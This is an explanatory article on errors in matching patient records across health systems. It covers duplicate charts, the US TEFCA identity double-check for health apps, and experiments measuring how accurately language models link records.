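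| Barboi and colleagues, Indiana | 2–20%, by sex and database | 3–30%, by age group and database | Two reviewers and a third for disputes |

The error rate of patient matching depends on the data and the threshold, so no single row gives a general rate. The Los Angeles hospitals compared current patients' details under a strict threshold, while the death register has no field for sex and its ages often differed from those in the exchange.

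### Who is missed

Linda Hayes is a typical missed patient. Surname changes accounted for 44% of the missed links in Los Angeles. In 27% of cases one record combined the new surname with the old one, and in 17% the surnames were different. Ross and colleagues noticed that these patients were often women who seemed to have married or divorced. Nicknames and misspelt first names each appeared in about 8% of cases. Birth dates differed in only six of the 379 cases they classified.

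The English study compared ethnic groups using odds ratios, which divide the odds of an error in one group by the odds in another, so 1 means no difference. Compared with white children, Black children had odds ratios of 3.59 for a missed link and 4.12 for a false one, and Asian children had odds ratios of 1.35 and 3.16. The false-link figures are imprecise because only 82 patients in that analysis had a false link, and the plausible range for Black children's false-link odds ratio is 1.81 to 9.38. Younger children also had more errors of both kinds.

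Moving the threshold would not fix this, because it reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, and the same children had more of both. Their records must be worse. Hagger-Johnson and colleagues suggest that staff may be unfamiliar with some naming conventions. The rules never compare names, so a misspelling can cause errors only indirectly, for instance when a clerk looks up a child's NHS number by name and finds the wrong one or none.

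Better methods have narrowed some of these gaps. *Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors* examined 17 years of English hospital data and found that missed links had become less common in recent years. Adding a scoring step after the fixed rules reduced missed links further and made estimates of readmission less biased for ethnic minorities. England's hospital statistics have since moved to a new person identifier. *Which people are most affected by changes to data linkage methodology?*, a researcher's comparison of the old and new identifiers, found that 91% of records were unaffected, but that deprivation still made a difference.

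In the Indiana study, which set out to measure differences between groups, sensitivity ranged from 0.70 to 0.97 across age groups, from 0.76 to 0.98 by sex and from 0.85 to 0.99 by ethnicity. For race, the range is 0.85 to 0.99 in the abstract but 0.58 to 0.99 in the results section. The 0.58 does not fit with the study's F1 scores for race, which combine sensitivity with the share of links that are correct and never fall below 0.85. With a sensitivity of 0.58, F1 could not exceed 0.73 even if every link were correct. So 0.58 is either a misprint or the result for a small group that the F1 range leaves out.

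These ranges also combine differences between racial groups with differences between databases. The significant differences that Barboi and colleagues describe are mostly between databases. For example, matching was less accurate for white, Black and Asian newborns in the screening records than for people of the same race in the statewide exchange. This is good evidence that poor data cause errors, but much weaker evidence that the matcher's accuracy differs between Black and white patients in the same database. Barboi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that accuracy varies with race. The study's design may hide such a difference, since a pair counted towards a racial group only if both records listed the same race. Accuracy varied most among pairs with missing or conflicting race entries.

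*Epidemiology of Patient Record Duplication* (2025) analysed duplicate charts among 3,018,413 patients of one large urban medical centre. The odds of having a duplicate were 1.35 times as high for Black patients as for white patients, and 1.48 times as high for Hispanic patients as for non-Hispanic patients. The odds for men were 0.88 times those for women, possibly because women change their surnames more often, though the study did not test that explanation.

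### How common duplicates are

Duplicates are easier to count than missed links between institutions, because one organisation can search its own index. South Africa's Western Cape province runs a health information exchange with a single patient index for its public services. Mutemaringa, Heekes and colleagues (2022) report in *Record linkage for Routinely Collected Health Data* that the share of duplicates in this index fell from about 16.8% in December 2015 to 9.6% in October 2020. Spelling errors caused most of the duplicates, and in about 22% both the first name and surname differed. Fewer than 30% of entries include a national identity number, because patients can get care without one. The fall may be partly due to better registration, and it does not show how many of the exchange's links are correct.

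An abstract by Greer (2020), in *Patient Matching Errors and Associated Safety Events*, gives a matching error rate of about 1%, or more than 700 patients, at a hospital system in Arkansas. *Duplicate Medical Records in the Inpatient Setting, Perceptions and Experiences* estimates that up to 10% of inpatients at the University of Colorado Hospital may have duplicate charts.

Articles on the subject often say that 5–10% of hospital records are duplicates and that registration errors cause 92% of these. Barboi and colleagues credit both figures to a 2009 survey of healthcare organisations in Minneapolis and St Paul. Pennic (2013), writing for a health technology site, credits the 92% to Johns Hopkins Hospital instead. A seventeen-year-old survey of one metropolitan area is weak evidence about hospitals today, and it seems uncertain whether the figures came from it.

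The usual cost figure is less well sourced. Barboi and colleagues write that identification errors add an average of $1,950 to each inpatient stay, citing a 2022 evaluation of matching software. RecordPoint's *Overcoming the hidden risks of duplicate medical records*, a software vendor's blog post, gives $1,950 as the highest cost of removing one duplicate, which is a different quantity. Until someone produces the original calculations, neither this figure nor the claim that misidentification costs American healthcare $6 billion a year in denied insurance claims is worth repeating.

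### Duplicate charts and deaths in hospital

Patients with duplicate charts may fare worse in hospital, according to a study published in *BMJ Quality & Safety* in February 2026. Gavriel Roda of the University of Colorado and colleagues studied adults admitted to 12 hospitals in one American health system between July 2022 and June 2023. According to BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, 11% of the 1,698 patients with duplicate charts died in hospital, compared with 2.5% of 4,388 similar patients without them. Of the patients with duplicates, 46% needed intensive care, compared with 19% of the others, and their average stay was 101 hours, compared with 74.

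HealthDay's *Odds of Adverse Patient Outcomes Increased for Patients With Duplicate Medical Charts* (2026) reports odds ratios, after further adjustment, of 4.7 for death in hospital, 3.5 for intensive care and 1.3 for readmission within 30 days. Odds ratios exaggerate differences in risk when an outcome is common. The press release describes patients with duplicate charts as "3.5 times more likely" to need intensive care, but their rate was 46%, which is only 2.4 times the 19% rate for other patients.

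It is unclear whether the second chart caused any of this. The researchers used propensity score matching, which uses recorded characteristics to estimate how likely each patient was to have a duplicate, then compares patients with similar estimates. Matching can balance only the characteristics included in the estimate, and the researchers could not account for how many diagnoses patients had or how often they had used healthcare.

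Both omissions matter because sick people make more visits, and each visit gives a clerk another chance to open a second chart. In the study of three million patients, the odds of a duplicate rose by about 10% for each point on the Charlson index, a score for serious long-term illnesses, and by about 1% for each encounter. On those figures, a patient with five more points and 50 more encounters than another has about 2.6 times the odds of a duplicate. The sicker patient is also more likely to die in hospital.

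Emergency admission may matter even more, because it can create the duplicate on the day the patient is most at risk. *Factors influencing digital review of pathology test results in an inpatient setting* describes how staff open a temporary record when someone arrives in an emergency with incomplete details. Suppose 30% of such patients die, a figure invented for this example, and 2.5% of everyone else does. If 31% of patients with duplicates had arrived that way, the death rate among patients with duplicates would reach 11% even if the extra charts harmed nobody. That share is plausible in a group where 46% needed intensive care.

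A duplicate record could also plausibly harm a patient. Test results filed under a temporary record are harder to find until someone merges the two records, and the Colorado researchers suggest that doctors may miss an allergy or lose time moving between charts. Merging has risks too, since at the University of Colorado Hospital it can delete active orders, which staff must then re-enter by hand. But if missing information had more than quadrupled deaths, emergency interventions would probably have risen sharply too, and they rose only from 5% to 6%.

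Roda and colleagues write that "a causal relationship has not been proved" and that data from one health system may not apply elsewhere. Their study is still good evidence that patients with duplicate charts are at high risk. Comparing patients whose duplicate existed before they fell ill with those whose second chart dates from the admission would be more informative.

Individual cases show how a missed link can harm a patient, but not how often this happens. *About duplicates*, from Primary Care Support England (PCSE), which handles administration for family doctors, gives the example of a patient who moved house. The new practice registered them without tracing their existing NHS number, so they got a second number and their medical history split in two. Clinicians who saw only half of it prescribed the wrong drugs and referred the patient late.

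### Why false links seldom get counted

The reverse error, in which two or more people share one NHS number, is officially called a confusion in England. PCSE's *Confusions* lists the possible results, which include the wrong treatment, exclusion from screening programmes and disclosure of one patient's details to another, but gives no figures for them. Resolving a confusion typically takes ten weeks because several practices and a national office have to agree on which records belong to which patient. More patients may be involved than first reported. In NHS Digital's *Confusion case study 1*, investigators looking into a suspected mix-up of two patients found three using the same number.

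Few places publish a count of linkage errors, but Australia did for a time. Certain breaches of My Health Record, its national system of online patient records, must be reported to the privacy regulator, the OAIC. In the year to June 2019, 27 notifications concerned "intertwined" Medicare records, in which people with similar details shared one record and Medicare sent data to the wrong person's file, according to the OAIC's *Annual Report of the Australian Information Commissioner's activities in relation to digital health* (2019). iTnews' *My Health Record data breaches fall* adds that these 27 were found through a deliberate search for intertwined records. The count therefore depends on how hard the agency looked, and is a poor guide to how many such records exist.

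People rarely find false links by accident. A patient can reveal a missing link by mentioning a clinic whose records aren't there, but a false link adds plausible data, and someone has to suspect that a real test result belongs to another person. Ross and colleagues mention that UCLA had received no reports of false links from its doctors in three years, which is reassuring only to the extent that the doctors would have noticed them. Care Everywhere also never rechecks an existing link, so errors can't be found that way either.

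Reporting systems also tend to record a different mistake, in which someone selects or manages the wrong patient's record. A doctor can remember making that mistake, but no one on the ward sees the software join two records overnight. In a Swiss survey, *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, doctors described 65 incidents of this kind, including a CT scan ordered for the wrong person. One doctor had opened a new patient's record but was still looking at the previous one. These errors can also create overlays, as when staff filed one patient's consent form in another's chart.

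A breach that causes no obvious injury may not have to be reported to a regulator. iTnews' *ADHA sees 'inconsequential' My Health Record data breach notices eroding trust* reports that the agency that runs My Health Record wants a higher threshold for reporting. The regulator objects that most of the notifications it received concerned intertwined records, which might not have met a test of serious harm but can point to faults in the wider system.

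In the year to June 2025 the regulator received 18 notifications about My Health Record, all from healthcare providers and none from Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. OAIC's *Annual report of the Australian Information Commissioner's activities in relation to digital health* (2025) does not break them down by cause. Services Australia may have sent none because Medicare has separated the records it had mixed up, or because nobody checked for such errors that year.

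## Identity checks when an app asks a national network for records

Health apps in the United States will soon have to look for false links, which hospitals seldom hear about. A procedure in force since 3 August 2026 governs requests that patients send through an app over the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA), the national network for exchanging health records. From 1 January 2027, an app must compare the identity details on a chart with the user's before it requests the rest of the chart.

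TEFCA is a set of agreements and technical rules under which eleven large networks connect directly to one another. Each network connects hospitals, clinics, software companies and apps. TEFCA itself does not store records. ONC, the health-technology office of the US Department of Health and Human Services, sets the policy, and the Sequoia Project, a non-profit, oversees the networks. Members shared 1.5 billion documents between December 2023 and August 2026, according to slides from the Sequoia Project's *RCE Monthly Information Call* (2026).

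Every request carries a code for its purpose, such as treatment, payment or public health. The Individual Access Services purpose covers people requesting their own records, usually through an app. HealthEx sends such requests. The insurer Oscar Health is also using HealthEx to bring members' records into its app for its own assistant (Pennic, 2026, *Oscar Health and HealthEx Leverage TEFCA Individual Access to Bring Medical Records*).

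### From the identity check to the hospital's answer

Before Linda Moore's app can send its first request, an approved identity company must verify who she is. Version 3.0 of the Sequoia Project's *Exchange Purpose (XP) Implementation SOP* (2026) requires this check to meet Identity Assurance Level 2, as defined by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The company must verify her again whenever her verified details change or expire.

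The company then gives the app a signed token, a short-lived digital statement of the details it has verified. A hospital can check the signature against the company's published key, which would reveal any change to the birth date along the way. Version 3.0 encourages hospitals to do this check but does not require it.

The app sends a patient discovery request to ask institutions whether they have a chart for the patient. The request must contain the patient's verified first name, surname, birth date, street address, city, state and ZIP code, and either an email address or a mobile number. Version 3.0 added the email address or mobile number, which should help, because the Los Angeles researchers found many missed links by searching on those details.

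The app must also pass on anything else the identity company verified, such as a middle name or a previous address. But identity companies do not have to be able to verify previous addresses or former surnames, so Linda's request may well leave out the name Hayes. The company may also add its own number for her, which stays the same if she opens a new account. If hospitals stored that number with her chart, they could use it to match later requests, though each identity company would have a different number for her.

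An institution that receives the request must support at least one of two ways of answering:

- **Login mode** (Response Mode 1) needs only a possible match. The institution points the app to its sign-in service, and Linda signs in with her portal password or passkey. A wrong guess leads to a login page she cannot get past, so the Sequoia Project recommends loose matching here, on as little as first name, surname and birth date.
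- **Direct mode** (Response Mode 2) needs a match that the institution can attribute to one person under its own matching policy. The institution must then reply without asking for a portal login. Typically it returns the identity details on the chart it found and an identifier for that chart, and the app uses the identifier to request the documents.

### The Demographics Double-Check

In direct mode, the app runs the Demographics Double-Check after it receives the identity details and before it requests any documents. The check compares those details with the ones the identity company verified and any Linda typed in herself, such as a nickname or an old address. Version 3.0 requires "an algorithm" for this but does not specify which fields must agree, how closely, or what score counts as a match.

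If the details don't match, the app must reject the response, discard the chart identifier and stop requesting records from that institution in direct mode. It may offer Linda the portal login instead. It must also notify the organisation that returned the details, either directly or through that organisation's network. Version 3.0 does not require that organisation to act on the report.

Linda's laboratory might return the chart of the Linda Moore born on 5 March. The app compares that date with Linda's, 4 March, and probably finds a different address and telephone number too. A strict check rejects the chart, so the 8.4% result never reaches the assistant. But if the laboratory has no address or telephone number on file, an app that allows a one-digit difference in birth dates will accept the chart, as the laboratory's software did. The app has much the same evidence as that software, and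 its main extra source is whatever the user has typed in.

CommonWell Health Alliance (2026), which runs one of the networks, also warns about twins with similar names at one address. An app can separate them by requiring an exact first-name match, but it will then also reject a chart kept under a nickname that the user never mentioned.

The check also has a legal purpose. Under HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, a hospital that releases a patient's information to the wrong person must generally treat the release as a breach unless it can show a low probability that the information was compromised. If the app stops before requesting documents, the hospital can argue that it disclosed only a name, a birth date and contact details. CommonWell wanted the networks to run the check so that a stranger's details would not reach the app, but the final text left the check to the apps.

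A second check causes more missed links, because a chart must pass both the institution's check and the app's. If matching software finds 83% of the charts that exist, as Ross and colleagues estimated for Care Everywhere, and the app wrongly rejects 5% of those, about 79% of existing charts get through. Offering the portal login would recover some of the missed charts.

### When a person reports a stranger's records

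A stranger's records can still pass the check. If Linda sees them and tells the company behind her app, the company must promptly inform the organisation linked to the system that sent them. That organisation would then probably be legally required to notify the other Linda Moore of a breach. The app company must also delete all the erroneous data from its own system. The Sequoia Project's March draft called only for a process for doing this, but the final text requires the deletion "in a timely manner", without setting a number of days.

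All of this depends on Linda noticing the stranger's records. The duty also covers only the app company's own system, not copies already passed to an assistant or text the assistant has written from them. Version 3.0 does not require the app to block the same records from coming back with the next request, which could happen if the hospital has not corrected its chart.

A companion document, the Sequoia Project's *Individual Access Service (IAS) Provider Requirements* (2026), also gives Linda the right to have the company delete everything it holds about her, apart from audit logs and anything the law requires it to keep. Deletion would remove the stranger's results along with her own.

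### The dispute over a required match

Institutions were already supposed to answer these requests before 2026, but many replied poorly or not at all. The Sequoia Project's *TEFCA Individual Access Services (IAS) Exchange Purpose Changes Under Consideration* (2026) attributes this to technical variation and unclear policy. The February document proposed requiring a reply whenever seven verified details matched, and a draft at the end of March specified which details counted.

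| | February proposal | March draft | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When an institution must release records without a portal login | Seven verified details match; details typed in by the patient can sometimes make up for a missing one | First name, surname and birth date match, plus any four others | Its own policy finds a unique match, if it offers direct mode |
| Details typed in by the patient | App must send them | App must send them | App need not send them |
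| Consent | No new consent message | Institution may require proof of consent from the app | No new consent message |
| Deadline for answering without a login | None | August 2027 at the latest | None |
| Double-check by the app | Proposed | Due August 2026 | Due January 2027 |

In *AHA Comments on TEFCA Individual Access Procedure* (2026), the American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other healthcare organisations, asked for a delay and raised three main objections. First, the consent process did not yet exist, and relying on an app's word would keep hospitals from verifying who was asking, which HIPAA requires. Second, nobody had validated the matching rule, and patients who type in their own details make mistakes. Third, the apps are not subject to the same privacy law, so the hospital would carry the legal risk of an app's error. The association wanted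 Congress to protect hospitals that follow the procedure, or regulators to confirm that following it satisfies the hospitals' duty to verify who is asking.

The Sequoia Project could not have settled liability, because its procedures cannot change federal law. The objection to the matching rule is less convincing as a warning about false links. CommonWell called the rule a high bar and compared it with a federal working group's approach, in which a name, a birth date and a telephone number or email address can be enough. Neither organisation gave an error rate for the rule. CommonWell proposed to measure one once replies were compulsory, by testing which details could be dropped without confusing two people.

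The rule would have missed many true matches. Street address, city, state and ZIP code counted as four of the seven details, so a name, a birth date and one complete address were enough. CommonWell noted that the records networks exchange often lack email addresses and telephone numbers, so many matches would have depended on the address. If two records of the same person agreed on first name 90% of the time, surname 95%, birth date 98% and full address 70%, only 59% of true pairs would agree on all four. Linda's heart clinic, which had her under a different surname and an address in another state, would not have had to answer under either the February or the March rules.

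Even so, a rule that covered 59% of true pairs would have guaranteed more than patients have now. CommonWell argued that waiting until 2027 would undermine trust in the network, and that it was better to start with a strict rule and loosen it with experience. Federal officials also pressed for access. In a June HHS announcement, Chris Klomp, the department's chief counselor, said that patients suffer when others withhold their health information, and promised to use every suitable regulatory tool against the practice.

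The final text left out the matching rules and the consent process, the two points the hospitals had contested most. The Sequoia Project had already dropped both from its second draft, in May. The American Hospital Association's *Updated TEFCA Recognized Coordinating Entity procedures retains provider verification* credits recommendations from the association and others for the changes. The final text kept the fuller set of verified details, the double-check and the duty to purge. It no longer required identity companies to be able to verify Social Security numbers, even the last four digits, although those digits would probably have told the two Linda Moores apart.

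A hospital can now comply by offering only a portal login, which does not help someone who never opened an account there or has lost access to it. A hospital that chooses direct mode can also set its matching policy as strictly as it likes. It has a reason to prefer missed links, because releasing the wrong chart may force it to report a breach, whereas failing to find the right one breaks no rule in version 3.0. The Sequoia Project intends to make direct mode compulsory "as soon as practicable", but has not set a date.

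The procedure has changed little since July. The agendas in the Sequoia Project's *Events, Webinars and Presentations* list a September session on common questions about individual access, but no new version of the procedure through November. Enforcement may matter more than revisions. In July, the Sequoia Project was reviewing how the eleven networks supervise their members, including whether apps follow the rules. Veterans Affairs and the military health system joined the national network in November, according to *HHS Welcomes VA and Defense Health to TEFCA to Unify Care* (Pennic, 2026).

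### Errors outside the double-check

The app compares the identity details attached to a chart, not the chart's contents. If a receptionist saved the other Linda's visit in our Linda's hospital chart, the name, birth date and address would still be our Linda's, so the chart would pass with the wrong visit in it. The same happens if the hospital's index has already merged the two women's charts. CommonWell cites such wrong merges as a reason to keep the duty to purge. The app might detect an overlay if a receptionist also replaced Linda's address and telephone number with the other woman's, but it could then reject the whole chart, including Linda's own records.

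The hospital may also return only one of Linda's two charts, and the app cannot detect that the other exists. If both charts are under Moore, the hospital may return nothing because neither match is unique.

The double-check cannot find a missed link either, because no chart comes back to compare. Even the loose matching recommended for login mode fails for Linda's heart clinic, because it still relies on the surname.

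The reply "no patient found" gives little indication of what went wrong. CommonWell describes a network of 2,000 organisations, five of which hold data on the patient. The network might have queried all 2,000 and received no reply in time. It might have queried only those within ten miles of the patient's home, which would never reach Linda's clinic in the next state. Or the five might have received the request and failed to match her. The app gets the same reply in each case.

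CommonWell suggests that a patient who gets records from only seven of her eight practices contact the eighth and update her details. That would work for Linda if she remembers the clinic and if the surname is the only obstacle. If the clinic's server had timed out, or nobody had queried it, she could correct her name there and still get no records.

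## Language models that do the matching themselves

TEFCA lets the app company choose how to run the double-check, and the company could use the language model it already runs. The model would be asked whether two sets of identity details describe the same person. An agent has a different task when it searches a hospital's index for "Linda Moore", gets five charts back and must choose one to open. An assistant that summarises a stack of documents is also matching records, even if it wasn't asked to, because a summary that refers to one "she" throughout treats all the documents as being about the same woman.

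Most experiments from 2025 and 2026 used records of companies, voters and people on sanctions lists. Few used patients.

### A yes-or-no question about two records

To check whether two records match, a program gives the model an instruction followed by both records as text, then reads its one-word answer. The program doesn't need estimates of *m* and *u*, because the model relies on what it learned in training, such as that Peggy is a form of Margaret.

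*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on 755,540 labelled pairs from lists of sanctioned people, politicians and companies. In 38% of the pairs, both records describe people. OpenSanctions, the organisation behind the data, had used a rule-based matcher in production. It reached an F1 of 91.3%, and the best language model, GPT-4o, reached 99.0%. The rule-based matcher had a low threshold so that analysts would see every possible match, and it accepted about 62% of the pairs that analysts had judged to be different, compared with about 4% for GPT-4o. It gave a score of 0.98 out of 1 to a pair of men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons who had the same name but different identity numbers and different fathers.

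The 99% overstates how well GPT-4o would do in hospital searches. In this collection 77% of the pairs are true matches, so a program that always answered yes would score 87% on the same measure. A third of the pairs, all true matches, were generated automatically by earlier merges. In a hospital search, most candidate records belong to other patients. If one candidate in ten were the right person and GPT-4o made errors at the same rates as in the test, about 74% of its links would be correct, compared with 98.8% in the test.

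The default prompt also suits the collection. It has the model look for contradictions and answer yes if it finds none, because "absence of data is NOT evidence of difference". Conventional scoring gives a blank field no weight too, but its prior odds count against a link until enough fields agree. With this prompt, a laboratory record containing only the name Linda Moore would match every Linda Moore in the country.

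The models' own errors were missing matches between names in different scripts and treating small discrepancies, such as a date one day off, as proof that two records belonged to different patients. The second error would keep the two Linda Moores' records separate, but it would also split the records of a patient whose birth date a clerk had mistyped.

*Leveraging Language Models for Automated Patient Record Linkage* (2025) tested the method on patient records from two sources in the Missouri Cancer Registry. Mistral-7B, a small model fine-tuned for the task, made 6 wrong predictions. The best model without fine-tuning, the larger Mistral-Small-24B, made 55. These are error counts rather than rates, but they suggest that fine-tuning matters more than size. For blocking, a mixture of rules and probabilistic scoring was more accurate and more efficient than a language model.

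### What a model can use that a score cannot

Nicknames are the usual example of where comparing letters fails. Software that does this gives "Robert" and "Roberta" a similarity score of 0.97, but "Robert" and "Bob" only 0.50. *EnsembleLink* (Dasanaike, 2026) describes a matcher built from small language models that correctly paired Tim Flynn with Timothy Bryant Flynn and Tony Daysog with Anthony Honda Daysog.

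Language models' advantage over conventional programs shrinks when records contain more than a name. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, Dasanaike (2026) altered North Carolina voter records one feature at a time and tried to link them back to the originals. The conventional programs fastLink and Splink beat EnsembleLink by four to six F1 points on nicknames, probably because the surname and birth year still matched. EnsembleLink did far better when the first name and surname were swapped or the name was written in Cyrillic. When records included names, birth year, city, ZIP code and street, the methods performed similarly.

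Replaced surnames were the most common cause of missed links in Los Angeles, and Splink handled them better when only names and birth year were available. A language model can learn from its training text that Bob is short for Robert, but not that Linda Hayes is now Linda Moore. Placeholder names cause a similar problem. *Enhancing Patient Identification Accuracy in Shared Child Health Records*, a study from Laos, gives the example "Eanoi", and recognising it as a placeholder does not identify the child.

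Clinical history might help more, since conventional matchers don't use it. The heart clinic's file could contain a letter to Linda's family doctor that mentions her remarriage, and a language model could find that mention. None of the experiments described here gave a model such material.

Using the history to judge whether a result is plausible is riskier. A first blood result in the diabetic range looks out of place in Linda's chart whether it belongs to a stranger or is her own first sign of diabetes, and a matcher that rejected surprising results would throw out the ones her doctor most needs to see. The chart would also look consistent because the matcher had rejected whatever didn't fit, so its consistency would not be evidence that the links were right.

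### Picking the best of a list

EnsembleLink's January version works much like an agent choosing a record after a name search. For each query, it retrieves up to 30 records with a similar meaning and up to 30 with similar runs of letters. A small language model then scores each candidate against the query, and the program picks the one with the highest score. On a task that linked California political candidates to a voter file, it was right 99.0% of the time, compared with 23.0% for fastLink. The test covered fewer than 200 people, all of whom had a correct match in the file, and the program made exactly one prediction for each. The test therefore could not show what the program would do with someone who was not in the file.

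It would link that person to a stranger. Ranking compares the candidates with one another, and some candidate always comes first. Suppose the laboratory's search returns three charts, none certain to be Linda's. Give "none of these" a weight of 1, the Linda Moore born a day later a weight of 0.02, and the other two women 0.0002 each. Then the chance that the near-namesake is the right choice looks like this:

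if the model must choose a chart: 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.0002 + 0.0002) = 98%

if it may answer "none of these": 0.02 / (1 + 0.0204) = 2%

The evidence about the chart is the same in both lines. The search adds to the risk of a wrong match because it returns the other patients who most resemble her, and a larger index is likely to contain someone more similar.

In the Los Angeles study, an estimated 15% of the patients Cedars-Sinai asked about had a UCLA record. If every search returned at least one chart, an agent that always opened the closest match would have opened the wrong patient's chart at least 85% of the time.

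The October paper measured this with North Carolina voters whose address had changed between the 2023 and 2025 voter files. Each method searched a million records using only name, suffix and birth year. In one version of the test, Dasanaike replaced the matching records for 400 of the 2,000 queries with other voters' records, so those 400 people had no true match. The "false links" column shows how many of them were linked anyway. This differs from the share of links that were wrong, which was 2.1% for EnsembleLink.

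| Method | Basis | True records found | People with no record who got a link | Share of links that would be false if 15% of people had a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fuzzylink | GPT-5.2 labels sample pairs to train a scorer | 94.4% | 1.0% (4 of 400) | 6% |
| fastLink | Fellegi-Sunter weights | 92.2% | 1.8% (7) | 10% |
| Jaro-Winkler | Similarity of letters | 93.9% | 4.5% (18) | 21% |
| EnsembleLink | Small language models and similarity of letters | 94.4% | 6.5% (26) | 28% |
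| Splink | Fellegi-Sunter weights | 93.4% | 8.8% (35) | 34% |

The last column applies each method's rates to the Los Angeles overlap, leaving out the few wrong links to people who do have a record. It is not a forecast for hospitals, which also compare full birth dates, addresses and telephone numbers.

The two conventional programs differed in how many strangers they linked, so using a language model did not by itself determine that number. The cut-off for accepting a match matters at least as much. Every method except fuzzylink used a cut-off tuned on 1,000 voters with known answers, and fuzzylink had the advantage that GPT-5.2 labelled some of the actual test pairs. When Dasanaike removed EnsembleLink's cut-off, so that it always took the best candidate, its F1 fell from 96.1% to 86.7%, and all 400 people without a record were linked to someone else's. In the version where everybody had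 a match, removing the cut-off did not lower F1 (97.8% against 97.5%). A developer who tests only on people known to be in the index will therefore find that always taking the best candidate works very well, and will miss the wrong links it makes for people without a record.

These rates depend heavily on the data. On two tables of consumer products, the same program linked 73% and 53% of the items that had no counterpart, compared with 6.5% for voters. Patient records are more like voter records than product listings, but voter files do not contain newborns under temporary names or children listed with a parent's telephone number. Forced choice would also fail for patients, because it fails whenever some of the people searched for are missing from the index.

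### Documents that arrive as one patient's

Linda's assistant receives a hospital summary, a list of medicines and a series of laboratory results, with a request to summarise the patient's records. The request implies that all the records belong to one patient. To notice the other Linda Moore's test, the model would have to check that assumption, and it may have little evidence to check it with, since a result can arrive as only a test name, a number and a date.

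The closest experiment used records of French companies. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, took 266 firms with at least 17 records each from a register of public contracts, where an official number shows which records belong together. They showed a model between one and sixteen verified records of a firm and asked whether a new record belonged to the same firm. Some of the new records came from other firms with similar names.

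Models were more likely to accept another patient's record when they were shown more records at once. Going from one record to sixteen raised the false match rate by 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points in six open models. The rate rose from 0.5% to 24.5% in Claude Sonnet 5 and from 0% to 22% in Claude Haiku 5.5. When Sonnet 5 was allowed to reason first, it still rose from 4.5% to 25.0%. The models also accepted far more true matches, but they barely improved at telling true matches from false ones, so most of the change came from a lower threshold for accepting a match.

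Repeating the first record sixteen times made five of the six open models stricter, so the length of the prompt was not the cause. Han and colleagues propose that each extra record adds features a stranger might share, such as a town or a word in the name, while the details that distinguish the stranger stay the same. A patient's chart accumulates features in the same way, so one with two surnames, four addresses and thirty years of diagnoses shares details with many more people than a single registration form does.

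One error also made the next more likely. When the researchers replaced one of four verified records with a stranger's, Qwen2.5-32B accepted a second record from that stranger's firm 55% of the time, up from 31%. All six open models accepted it more often after the swap. In Linda's case, once the June blood test is in the file, a later clinic letter about the other woman's diabetes agrees with it.

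The effect of size disappeared on Czech and Bulgarian contract notices, where one record with its full address was nearly enough to identify a company. Patient records that show a full name, birth date and address may behave more like these. The contamination effect still appeared in 11 of 12 comparisons, and in Qwen2.5-32B it raised acceptance of the intruder's second record from 2.4% to 67.5%. All of these models were asked whether records belonged to the same entity. An assistant writing a summary is not asked this, so its behaviour could be worse, but this experiment did not test that.

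One remedy is to have the model sort the documents by person before it writes anything. *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models* (Fu, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2025) studied prompts that group records by entity in general data. In its worked example, sorting eight records takes 13 calls to the model with one yes-or-no question per call, 7 with two questions per call, and 5 if the model groups up to four records at a time. Across nine data sets, the method needed up to five times fewer calls. It worked best on about nine records belonging to four entities, with each entity's records next to one another. A check that caught suspect groupings and rebuilt the set raised the combined quality score by up to 75% but took 10% more time.

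That recipe doesn't suit a medical chart, which may contain hundreds of documents, nearly all from one person, with a stranger's scattered among them in date order. Grouping the documents by person first would require already knowing whose they are. Han and colleagues found that as the set grew, models told to sort records increasingly left the new record out of its group, whether or not it belonged there. Linda's assistant would therefore probably accept fewer strangers' documents, but it would also leave out more of her own letters.

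### Unstable answers, confidence, cost and privacy

A small change in the wording of an instruction can change which records a model matches. With sixteen records in view, the open model OLMo-2 accepted 44% of the true new records in Han and colleagues' main test, but fewer than 1% after they reworded the instruction. Changing the model can also change the matches, and a newer model is not always better. In Smith and colleagues' test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed 4% of true matches and the later Claude Opus 4.5 missed 8%. A hospital that relied on a hosted model could see its links change after an upgrade unrelated to matching. Open models such as those in EnsembleLink avoid this because the same version gives the same answer every time.

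A model's stated confidence may not help to find its errors. When Qwen2.5-32B matched records to groups of eight or more, it gave 83% of its wrong answers a probability of at least 0.9999, so no threshold on that scale can separate them from the right ones. Other models' probabilities can be more useful. On the North Carolina voters, the average gap between stated probability and actual accuracy was 0.07 for fuzzylink, 0.02 for fastLink and 0.01 for Splink, and rescaling on a small labelled sample reduced fuzzylink's gap to 0.01. Han and colleagues found that a single threshold set on labelled data raised the share of true records found by 1.3 to 2.1 times in five of six models, with no detectable loss of precision. A hospital needs a few hundred pairs with known answers from its own patients before it can trust any of these numbers.

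Cost rules out using a language model to compare every possible pair of records, but rarely rules out comparing the pairs left after blocking. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri and colleagues, 2026), a report by engineers at Walmart, puts a leading commercial model at about $450 per million pairs and two seconds per pair. For the two files of 10,000 people described earlier, the 100 million possible pairs would cost $45,000, and the 10 million left after blocking would cost $4,500. Time is the larger obstacle, because comparing 10 million pairs one after another would take 231 days. The engineers used the expensive model only to label training examples for a small one, which then compared pairs for $12 per million.

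Privacy is a harder problem to solve, because matching relies on the names and birth dates that hospitals can often remove before sending text to an outside service. *Can open source large language models be used for tumor documentation* (2025) explains that German data protection rules out uploading patient data to cloud models such as GPT-4 in routine care, which leaves models that a hospital can run itself. The trained Mistral-7B from the Missouri study is small enough for that, so the privacy objection applies to externally hosted models, not to language-model matching in general.

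### Leaving the doubtful pairs to the model

In a hybrid system, conventional software scores every pair, accepts the clear matches and rejects the clear non-matches, and a language model reviews only the pairs in between. If those were 5% of the 10 million pairs, the review would cost $225 at the commercial price and take under 12 days one pair at a time, or a few hours with enough calls in parallel. A hospital searching overnight seldom has a person to review these pairs, so the model would fill that role.

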